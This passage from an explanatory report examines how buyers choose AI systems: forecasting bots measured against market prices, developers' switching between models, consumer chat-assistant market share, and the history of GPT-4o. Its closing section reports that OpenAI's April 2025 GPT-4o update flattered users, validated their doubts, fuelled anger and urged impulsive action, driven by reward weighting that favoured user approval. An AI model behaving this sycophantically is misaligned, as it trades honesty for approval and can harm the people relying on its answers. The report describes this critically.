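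The summer gap was smaller still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935), so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. But the top four individual forecasters were all professionals. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so a buyer who picked a bot without checking its record could do much worse than one who hired a good human.

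Together, these results make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as about as accurate as the best people on questions that will soon have clear answers. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that they "equal or beat" top humans on such questions.

### Are the systems copying the market?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the July result. Its *Not So Fast* objects to the old human baseline and says that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but on ForecastBench they worked largely alone and updated little. It also says many of the questions differ from those its clients ask. "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question, but climate records will settle it.

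Good Judgment's most interesting objection is that AI systems can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying market prices. For these questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens amounts to a forecast of about 36%. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices.

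According to Good Judgment, its forecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the Brier scores for forecasts of 100% and 92% then differ by only 0.0064, so one success is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the copying objection on 423,396 forecasts and worked out what someone would score by submitting the displayed price unchanged. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

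| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| The displayed price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The objection is fair for most systems. The baseline models did little better than answering 50% to every question when they weren't shown the price, and worse than copying the price when they were. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the displayed price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

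Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. The correction arguably isn't needed for these two, because both sides in the dispute had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right. Good Judgment's objection therefore applies to most AI entries but doesn't show that its own forecasters are better than the best AI entry. Proving that any system copies the market price is also hard, because a good independent forecaster will often arrive near it too.

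*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by another forecasting firm, Vaticinus Research, concludes from 25 ForecastBench rounds that leading language models add almost no information to a market price, and that bigger models have not changed this. Human superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the only round for which their forecasts are public. This was again the 2024 round, and only 57 of its forecasts on market questions had been resolved by August 2026.

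A company that wants to know whether the central bank will cut rates can look up the market price for free, so it should pay for an AI forecast only if the forecast improves on that price or if no market covers the question. Many questions have no market, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt or a particular permit will arrive by June. The scores of systems that rely on market prices are weak evidence of how well those systems would forecast such questions.

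### Who pays for the forecasts

Startups such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell AI forecasts. Their systems usually combine a general model like ChatGPT or Claude with a program that guides it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one such purchase. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance after five minutes, citing 212 sources, and the forecast cost $8 in credits. Preseen's system put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%, depending on the wording. This agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040.

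AI forecasts cost much less than human ones. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a forecasting question, so only a few institutions use them, for a few very important decisions.

There is little evidence about who buys AI forecasts. Most of Alexander's evidence is what founders told him about their own trading. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes them, but he did not publish account statements, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell a blogger about it. Stronger evidence comes from a Metaculus tournament about financial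 markets, where the scores are public and Preseen's bot beat every human.

This evidence doesn't show how much investors have put into the three companies, which organisations pay them, or whether their clients change any decisions because of the forecasts. Evidence about governments is also limited. They clearly use AI weather forecasts, but Alexander writes about officials consulting AI on world events as something to hope for. At least one business in this field, Good Judgment, uses AI for tasks such as writing questions and reports, but it keeps humans involved in all its client work.

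If the trading profits are real, they show that an accurate forecaster can succeed without persuading anyone. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill passes and costs 40 cents, but the true chance is 50%. A trader whose AI forecasts this correctly buys the contract and makes 10 cents on average. An adviser with the same forecast has to convince a client who may trust the market, dislike the answer or prefer a more confident consultant. Trading is also a harder test than ForecastBench in one respect, because a system that copies the market would forecast 40% and give the trader no reason to buy.

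The whole economy may not reward accuracy in this way. When Alexander asked the Kalshi trader whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the trader said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Most people who need forecasts also aren't traders. A minister deciding whether to build a flood barrier can't make money from the forecast alone and has to persuade colleagues to act on it.

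### How long it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Clients who can't trade on a forecast could still score its accuracy, but it would take a long time to learn much that way. In the example of the bill, the AI's forecast is 50% and the market's is 40%. If the AI is right, the market's Brier score will be worse by (0.4 − 0.5)², or 0.01, on average. That gap is small, even though the same difference in forecasts was worth 10 cents on a 40-cent contract.

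Now suppose a buyer compares two forecasters whose average Brier scores differ by 0.01. On any single question luck matters far more than skill, so suppose the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15. After *n* independent questions, the uncertainty in the average difference (its standard error) is 0.15/√*n*. For a gap of 0.01 to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level, it has to be at least 1.96 times this uncertainty:

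*n* = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

Even with 860 questions, the buyer has only about an even chance of detecting the difference, because luck will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 1,760 questions. Someone who gets one answer a week would need more than 16 years to reach 860, and both forecasters would be long out of date by then. A firm that gets 20 answers a week would need about ten months. On the same assumptions, a tournament with 50 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 0.06 or more.

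Weather agencies have more than enough forecasts to tell within a season or so which of two systems is more accurate. ECMWF's machine-learning models produce new forecasts for the whole globe four times a day, though these aren't all independent tests because neighbouring towns have similar weather.

Buyers of other forecasts can use scores from ForecastBench and Metaculus. These scores help if the systems are as good on the buyer's questions as on the public ones, but for some kinds of question they may not be. Decision makers often want conditional forecasts, for example how crime will change if a city cuts its police budget. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts anyway. Researchers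 at the Institute are now using a computer strategy game to study cause and effect, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Whether people will act on them

Alexander gives several reasons to expect wider use. AI forecasts are cheap enough to buy while reading the news. They may also seem more natural than human forecasts, he argues, because people who scoff at a pundit's "11%" already expect a machine to be that precise. His most original argument is that an AI system could become a widely recognized brand. Not everyone can hire Nate Silver, a famous election forecaster, and "some superforecasters" means little to most people, but everyone can use the same AI system. If it earned a reputation like Silver's, people could cite it and expect others to know how far to trust it. In this account, a brand helps accurate forecasters win users, because buyers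 who can't score 860 questions themselves can rely on a reputation earned in public.

He is more doubtful about politics. Many policies survive although hardly any expert supports them, and he sees no strong reason to think that adding an AI expert would change this. He also notes that intelligent people, including some who build or invest in AI, post false claims online that a quick check with a chatbot would correct.

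Alexander's best evidence is his own response to AI forecasts. He asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His movement had just put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He admits to an "uh oh" moment, but decided the question was probably outside what the systems were good at and kept hoping for the treaty.

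This decision was defensible. AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI, and in November Alexander gave an example of forecasters underestimating its progress. In the summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2026. Money spent on the campaign could also be worthwhile even if a treaty is unlikely, depending on how much the campaign raises the chance of a treaty and how much good the treaty would do. But Alexander is about as sympathetic a customer as these companies will find, and he wrote that he had rejected the systems the first time they seriously challenged his worldview. Customers less interested in forecasting may reject them for much weaker reasons.

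Even people who accept a forecast may not know what to do with it. De Neufville points out that a single probability is of limited use to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why an event is likely and what would change its likelihood. He thinks AI can help because it can answer follow-up questions and explore alternatives that would take a human team too long. If he is right, buyers will judge these systems partly by their explanations, which are easier to read than a track record but don't show whether the forecasts are accurate.

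Harford has a different worry, which would remain even if the forecasts were perfect. He compares buying a forecast with having a chatbot write an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked for it misses the thinking involved in drafting it. A good planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to work through what might happen, and they learn from this even if they never agree on a number. Taking part in forecasting tournaments also tends to reduce political polarisation, according to research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that Harford cites, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. An organisation could buy the $8 forecast and still hold the planning exercise, but the exercise will be harder to justify as forecasts become cheaper and more accurate.

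## Coding tools and chat apps: performance, brand and ease of use

A programmer who asks an AI for code that sorts a customer list can run it and see in seconds whether it works, whereas an organisation that buys a forecast may wait years to learn whether it was right. The same models power chat apps, but someone who asks one whether to remortgage, or how to handle a difficult brother, usually has no comparable test. If quick checking helps accurate systems win, programmers should move to better models sooner than chat users do, and chat users should rely more on familiar names and on whichever app came with their phone. The evidence mostly fits, though programmers also care a good deal about price, and some chat users seem to choose on performance.

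Programmers can catch crashes and wrong results by running code, but only on the cases they try. A program can pass every test and still have a security hole that an attacker finds a year later.

### How fast developers change models

Companies that build software on AI models usually reach them through an API, a connection that lets one program send text to another and get a reply. They pay by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single API, so developers can try a rival model by changing very little of their code.

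The economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter's records in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) and found that new models gain users rapidly and then level off within weeks. A larger study has since replaced that analysis. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter's data with records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service whose customers include more established firms. (Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and Fradkin has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.)

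They found that the most used models changed quickly. The ten models used most on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens that month, up from about 30% in September. In February, none of them had been released. The leading company changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% around midyear. From late August, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a large share from both.

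Many of these moves were upgrades. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Later Claude models also took the lead in programming as soon as they appeared. So developers quickly adopted a better model, at least from a company they already used. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seems to have attracted new use instead of taking it from rivals. These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so a large new customer arriving in the same week could distort them.

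Developers try many more models than they keep. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage in *State of AI*. Drawing on their study, the investor Tunguz (2025) reports that most models lose 60–70% of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40–50%, compared with 25–35% for GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1. Developers who test models before settling on one would produce roughly this pattern, although some presumably left because a project had ended.

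### How much quality developers buy

Most developers don't use the best model available, so accuracy isn't all that matters to them. Demirer and colleagues measured quality with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines eight benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, while models that scored 0.6 or less processed about 90% of tokens.

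Developers bought different levels of quality for different jobs. Tokens used for programming went through models with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. The lower figures for translation may reflect careful buying, since checking can lead customers to a model that is good enough as well as to the best one. For example, a shop that translates product labels can try a cheap model and an expensive one on a few hundred labels, and it has no reason to pay more if the cheap one gets them right.

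Legal work is harder to explain this way. Developers paid only $0.16 per million input tokens for it, although legal mistakes can be expensive and take a long time to discover. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly young app companies, and a few that sort documents in bulk could account for the low price.

To find out how strongly demand responds to price, Demirer and colleagues used open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies may sell the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare sellers while holding the model constant:

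log *Q* = β log *P* + other factors

Here *Q* is the number of tokens a seller handles in a day, *P* is its price and β is the price elasticity. The other factors include speed, delay and lasting differences between sellers. The estimate of β was −1.11, so a seller that charged 10% more would handle about 10% fewer tokens. When the researchers ignored which model each seller was offering, the estimate was −0.55, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular.

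Customers can let OpenRouter's software pick the seller, and the software takes price into account, so some of this price sensitivity comes from the software. The estimate also doesn't show how much accuracy buyers would give up for a lower price, because every seller in the comparison offers the same model. That trade-off is hard to measure from market records because the posted prices of individual models barely change, as Lisk (2026) explains in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*.

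Brand may matter to developers too. Open models were about 87% cheaper in 2025 than closed ones with the same index score, yet they ended the year with about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens, after reaching 45% in August. Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations, which can't be separated with the data. The index may miss something that makes closed models better, or buyers may value open models less because of weaker reputations, privacy worries or poorer customer support.

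If reputation held open models back, it didn't for long. According to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, Chinese open models now handle more than half of OpenRouter's usage. The investment research firm takes this as a sign that developers buy enough quality for each task rather than the most prestigious model. But that share measures tokens, not spending, so the most capable models can lose most of the traffic and still earn most of the revenue. If half of all tokens went through models that cost 87% less than the rest, those models would receive only about 12% of the spending (0.13 ÷ 1.13).

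### One supplier or several

On Azure, the share of firms that used several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still used a single model for more than 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues think the remaining usage is mainly experimentation. Azure's closed models came mostly from OpenAI at the time, so a firm counted as using several models may have used several versions from one company.

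*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of business teams changed AI suppliers in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Yet Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. Shares could shift this much with little switching because businesses tend to add suppliers without dropping the old ones, and because total spending grew so much that shares depended mostly on where the new money went. The figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

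A team that could test six suppliers every quarter may reasonably choose not to, because it would have to pay engineers to run the tests, rewrite instructions tuned for one model and get security approval for another. The 11% figure also doesn't show how many teams compared suppliers and decided they already had the best one.

Revenue figures also leave it unclear why customers chose a supplier. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), OpenAI had annualised revenue of $25 billion at the end of February 2026 (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year), of which ChatGPT accounted for about 66%. A company's revenue may grow because its models write better code, or because it hired more salespeople, secured more computing power or got its model into a popular coding tool. A company also earns more from each customer who stays if its model uses more tokens to do the same job. The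 release-date comparisons are better evidence that performance matters, because use changed within days of a new model's arrival, while sales teams and reputations change more slowly.

### How far ahead ChatGPT is

ChatGPT leads the general chat market, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers six chatbots in September 2026 and counts each visit to a website or app as a session. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports analytics firm Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the global market for AI assistant apps in May, its first share below half. Part of the gap between the two estimates may arise because ChatGPT users open it more often than other people open its rivals.

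The companies' own counts are also hard to compare, because OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly ones. OpenAI cites about 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google says Gemini passed 1 billion monthly users in August, up from roughly 400 million in May 2025. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month, whom a weekly count would usually miss. Claude is much smaller but has grown fastest in percentage terms. Its share of visits to chatbot websites rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026.

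The most useful evidence about why people choose one assistant over another comes from a survey of 1,999 American AI users in June 2026. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked which assistants people had heard of, which they had used in the past month and which they used for most of their tasks. The last column of this table divides the share who made an assistant their main one by the share who used it at all:

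| Assistant | Heard of it | Used in past month | Main assistant | Main, as share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Zou works for a company called Profound and recruited participants through an online panel, which seems to have attracted keen users. About 32% of the ChatGPT users in the survey had a paid plan. *The Inference Bottleneck* gives a worldwide figure of about 6% in February, based on 50 million paying subscribers and 900 million weekly users. The survey is therefore better for comparing assistants than for estimating how many people pay for them.

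### Names and first impressions

Name recognition explains little of the difference. Almost everyone in Zou's survey had heard of both ChatGPT and Gemini, but more than twice as many people chose ChatGPT as their main assistant as chose Gemini. Claude, Copilot and Meta AI were about equally well known, yet nearly twelve times as many people chose Claude as chose Meta AI.

People may still trust an assistant more because its name is familiar. Among people who knew of an assistant but didn't use it, 60% put Gemini among the three they trusted most, 54% put ChatGPT there and 41% put Claude there. The figures were much closer among users, at about 78% for ChatGPT and 76% for Claude. Among people who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. Zou concludes that smaller assistants have to earn trust through use, but concedes that the survey can't rule out that people start using an assistant because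 they already trust it.

Being the first AI chat tool a person tries may matter more than being famous. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 AI users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks, and used 237 of the responses to compare assistants. ChatGPT had been the first AI chat tool for 72% of its users. Those users rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while users who had started with another tool rated it 2.82.

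Awan and colleagues think that people judge other assistants by the standard their first one set. This is plausible, but an early lead could also produce a gap in ratings without changing anyone's opinion. People who had tried another assistant first had something to compare ChatGPT with, and some may have opened it only for tasks their favourite couldn't do. The comparison also leaves out people who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left. Economists have theories of how an early lead can lock in a market, but these two surveys weren't designed to test them.

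### Assistants that come with the phone

Google builds Gemini into Android phones, Gmail and Search, and International Business Times credits this distribution for some of Gemini's growth. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office, and Meta puts its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. If distribution were enough to win users, all three assistants should do well.

Judging by the table, it seems good at getting people to try an assistant but much less good at making that assistant their favourite. Meta AI reached about one in five AI users in a month, but almost none of them used it for most of their tasks. Copilot did a little better. Gemini did far better than either, with a third of its users making it their main assistant, so something else must have helped it, perhaps its quality, Google's reputation or the convenience of an assistant that can already see the user's email.

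Gemini's main users were also the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks (38%, compared with 51% of Claude's). Zou calls Gemini a "settled default" for them. It is hard to tell from a survey whether they settled because Gemini was good enough or because switching took effort. One way to find out would be to sell some phones with one assistant installed and some with another, then see which assistant people use a year later.

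Copilot's figures partly reflect choices made by organisations rather than by users. Only 28% of Copilot users with a paid plan paid for it themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. The other Copilot users with a paid plan had it through an employer or school, which may have chosen it because it came with software the organisation already had.

### Free versions, habit and memory

Most people pay nothing for their assistant, so rivals can't win them over with a lower price. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of these, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would leave for a rival, and 14.5% would stop using AI tools. The question was hypothetical, and people often keep subscriptions they threaten to cancel. Paying also didn't seem to make people much happier. Those who paid gave an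 average rating of 3.87, compared with 3.72 from those who didn't, and the gap is small enough to be chance.

Zou ran a more careful test in which people chose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price, whether staff could read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained advertising. People would pay about $11.20 a month to stop staff from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Accuracy wasn't among the features, so the experiment didn't measure what people would pay for fewer wrong answers, though the method would suit that question well.

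Switching between assistants is easy in principle, but people who try a second one don't necessarily come to rely on it. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 82% of people used at least two assistants, and the researchers conclude that switching costs are negligible. Zou's results suggest a more cautious conclusion, because about 80% of users had tried a second assistant but only 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. Zou also asked users how important habit was in their choice, and even Claude's main users, who gave it the lowest rating, put it at 3.3 out of 5.

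Stored memory could make switching harder, because an assistant that remembers a user's job, children and allergies has an advantage over a more accurate one that has to ask. Neither survey separated this effect from ordinary habit. But when Awan and colleagues asked people which feature they most wanted, long-term memory came second with 11.9% of the answers, behind image and video generation (15.7%) and ahead of better factual accuracy (8.8%).

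### Whether chat users choose on quality

When Awan and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to rate nine reasons for choosing it, interface design came first with 4.06 out of 5, followed by speed with 3.86. Claude's users rated suitability for work highest (3.84), then answer quality (3.80). DeepSeek's users were most influenced by other people's recommendations (4.02) and gave its interface only 3.00. The researchers conclude that people choose ChatGPT for its interface and Claude for its answers. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because ChatGPT's users could have rated answer quality as high as 3.83 without it making their top three.

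The same survey found almost identical satisfaction with Claude (3.80), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78). This could be because the three were about equally good for everyday purposes or because users couldn't tell which was better, and the ratings would look the same either way. When people described their biggest frustration with AI, 22.4% of the answers were about made-up facts or citations, the most common complaint, and only 2.9% were about sycophancy. Users clearly dislike errors they notice, but a flattering answer gives them less reason to complain.

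How accurate people think an assistant is also tracks its popularity fairly closely. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* describes a YouGov survey from July 2026 in which 33.7% of recent US users preferred ChatGPT and 18.2% preferred Gemini. People also saw these two as the most accurate, followed by Claude, though this ranking reflects opinion rather than measured accuracy. Users may prefer the assistants they think are accurate, or they may assume an assistant is accurate because they prefer it.

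The best evidence that it matters whether users can check answers comes from Zou's sample. Among people who used AI for coding, 39% used ChatGPT as their main assistant, 33% used Claude and 15% used Gemini. Among all users, Claude's share was 7%. Claude has a less familiar name and doesn't come preinstalled on phones, but it came close to ChatGPT in the task where users can most easily see whether an answer works. Ratings from Awan and colleagues fit this pattern. Claude's users gave it 4.00 out of 5 for technical tasks, while Gemini's users gave Gemini 3.19, a gap too large to be chance.

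Other explanations are possible. Claude's main users are younger and better paid than Gemini's, and programmers may choose whatever their colleagues use. Also, 11% of Claude's users had a plan from an employer or school, compared with 6% of Gemini's. But a colleague's recommendation is partly based on what happened when someone ran the code, so word of mouth may convey accuracy better in coding than in, say, relationship advice.

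Some people switch for reasons unrelated to the answers they get. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports that Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps and that users gave political and ethical reasons for switching. A boycott of ChatGPT had already begun, and Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports its organisers' claim that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions. Even if all of them were subscribers and did cancel, they would have made up only about 1.4% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers. The boycott alone can't explain the decline in ChatGPT's market share, but it shows that users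 can switch quickly.

People also become attached to one model's personality, as OpenAI found when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o.

### The same answer under another name

A survey can't separate the effect of a brand from that of the product, but an experiment could do so by showing people the same answer and telling some that it came from ChatGPT, others Gemini and the rest Claude. Published experiments of this kind with human participants are hard to find.

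The nearest study is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026). In it, 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds, either about government surveillance or about whether social media makes people stupid. Half the participants read that the chatbot was "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and the other half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

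Before the debate, participants had less trust in the character (such as the honesty and good intentions) of the chatbot labelled Chinese, but no less in its competence. Both versions still changed people's opinions substantially, and the label made no detectable difference to the size of the change. People also conceded points and argued back about equally often with both versions.

This suggests that a suspicious label may have little effect once a conversation has started. It is weaker evidence about brand in the usual sense, because both names were invented and nobody had any experience of either. Participants also couldn't choose their chatbot. Outside the laboratory, someone who distrusts a company's motives may never open its app, so the label could greatly reduce adoption even if it has no effect on persuasion.

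*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested the effect of real brand names, but with AI models as the judges. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compared texts that they had written, sometimes under false labels. Claude's texts received 60% of the preferences when labelled as Claude's and about 18% when labelled as Gemini's. The models may have learned these associations from what people write about the three products, but the results don't show that people would judge the texts the same way.

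Experiments that compare "AI" and "human" labels are more common. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), for example, people gave comments an average trust rating of 3.69 when they thought a human had written them and 2.93 when they thought an AI had. Such results may help explain why some people avoid AI advice altogether, but they don't help predict whether someone who wants it will choose ChatGPT or Claude.

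### Grok and the promise of truth

xAI has made accuracy part of its brand by presenting its assistant, Grok, as "truth-seeking". If users both wanted the truth and believed the claim, Grok should be more popular than it is. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found in February that 8% of US adults used Grok, slightly more than the 6% who used Claude. But in Zou's survey four months later, Grok was the main assistant for only 1.8% of AI users, and International Business Times reports that its growth has since stalled.

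Grok's low uptake doesn't mean that users passed over an unusually accurate assistant, because a slogan is poor evidence of accuracy. One xAI system was among those statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but that score doesn't show how often Grok gets a medical question or a historical date right. Neither Zou nor Awan and colleagues checked any assistant's answers.

xAI's clearest success with developers had little to do with truth. Grok Code Fast 1, which it released in August 2025 and promoted as a fast and cheap coding model, replaced Anthropic's models as the most used for programming on OpenRouter. Of the major releases that Demirer and colleagues examined, it was the only one that coincided with an unusual jump in total use of the marketplace. These customers could run the code, and many seem to have decided that a quick and inexpensive model was good enough.

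Organisations show less interest in the chat assistant. Only 3% of Grok's users in Zou's survey had a plan from an employer or school, compared with 20% of Copilot's. An organisation could test the claim that Grok is truthful on its own documents before buying, although it might turn Grok down for other reasons, such as price, security or Musk's politics.

People who do choose Grok may understand "truth" differently. In Awan and colleagues' survey, the reason that the 26 Grok users rated highest was its policy on what it will and won't say, at 3.69 out of 5. Users of the other assistants all rated content policy lower. A few PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness also had censorship in mind. An assistant can meet this demand by refusing fewer requests, even if its answers are no more accurate.

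## GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026: an agreeable model, its withdrawal and its users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. Many users loved its warmth, and critics accused it of sycophancy. OpenAI made it more agreeable in April 2025, undid that change within days, tried to retire the model in August and did retire it in February 2026. Each step offers some evidence about what users reward, most of it from OpenAI's accounts and from journalists who interviewed its staff.

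Users had already helped to shape GPT-4o. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices, a form of training on human ratings. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the public liked them far more than OpenAI expected. One person said the approach had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users. Some staff had warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

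### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals, which score the model's answers on things such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

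For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model. Suppose an honest answer to the café owner scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

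OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen this memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. The New York Times reported that when someone jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

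### Why OpenAI released it

Before a release, OpenAI tests each new version on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations. It then runs A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups' ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use ChatGPT. The April version did well on both kinds of test, but neither was designed to detect sycophancy.

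The most detailed account of the A/B tests is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

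HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

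According to both accounts, OpenAI weighed good test results against the testers' impressions and released the update because users in the A/B tests had liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Complaints began almost at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. But the earlier version was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding, so users couldn't have those gains without the sycophancy.

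OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. The Times reported that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### What a few days of A/B testing can miss

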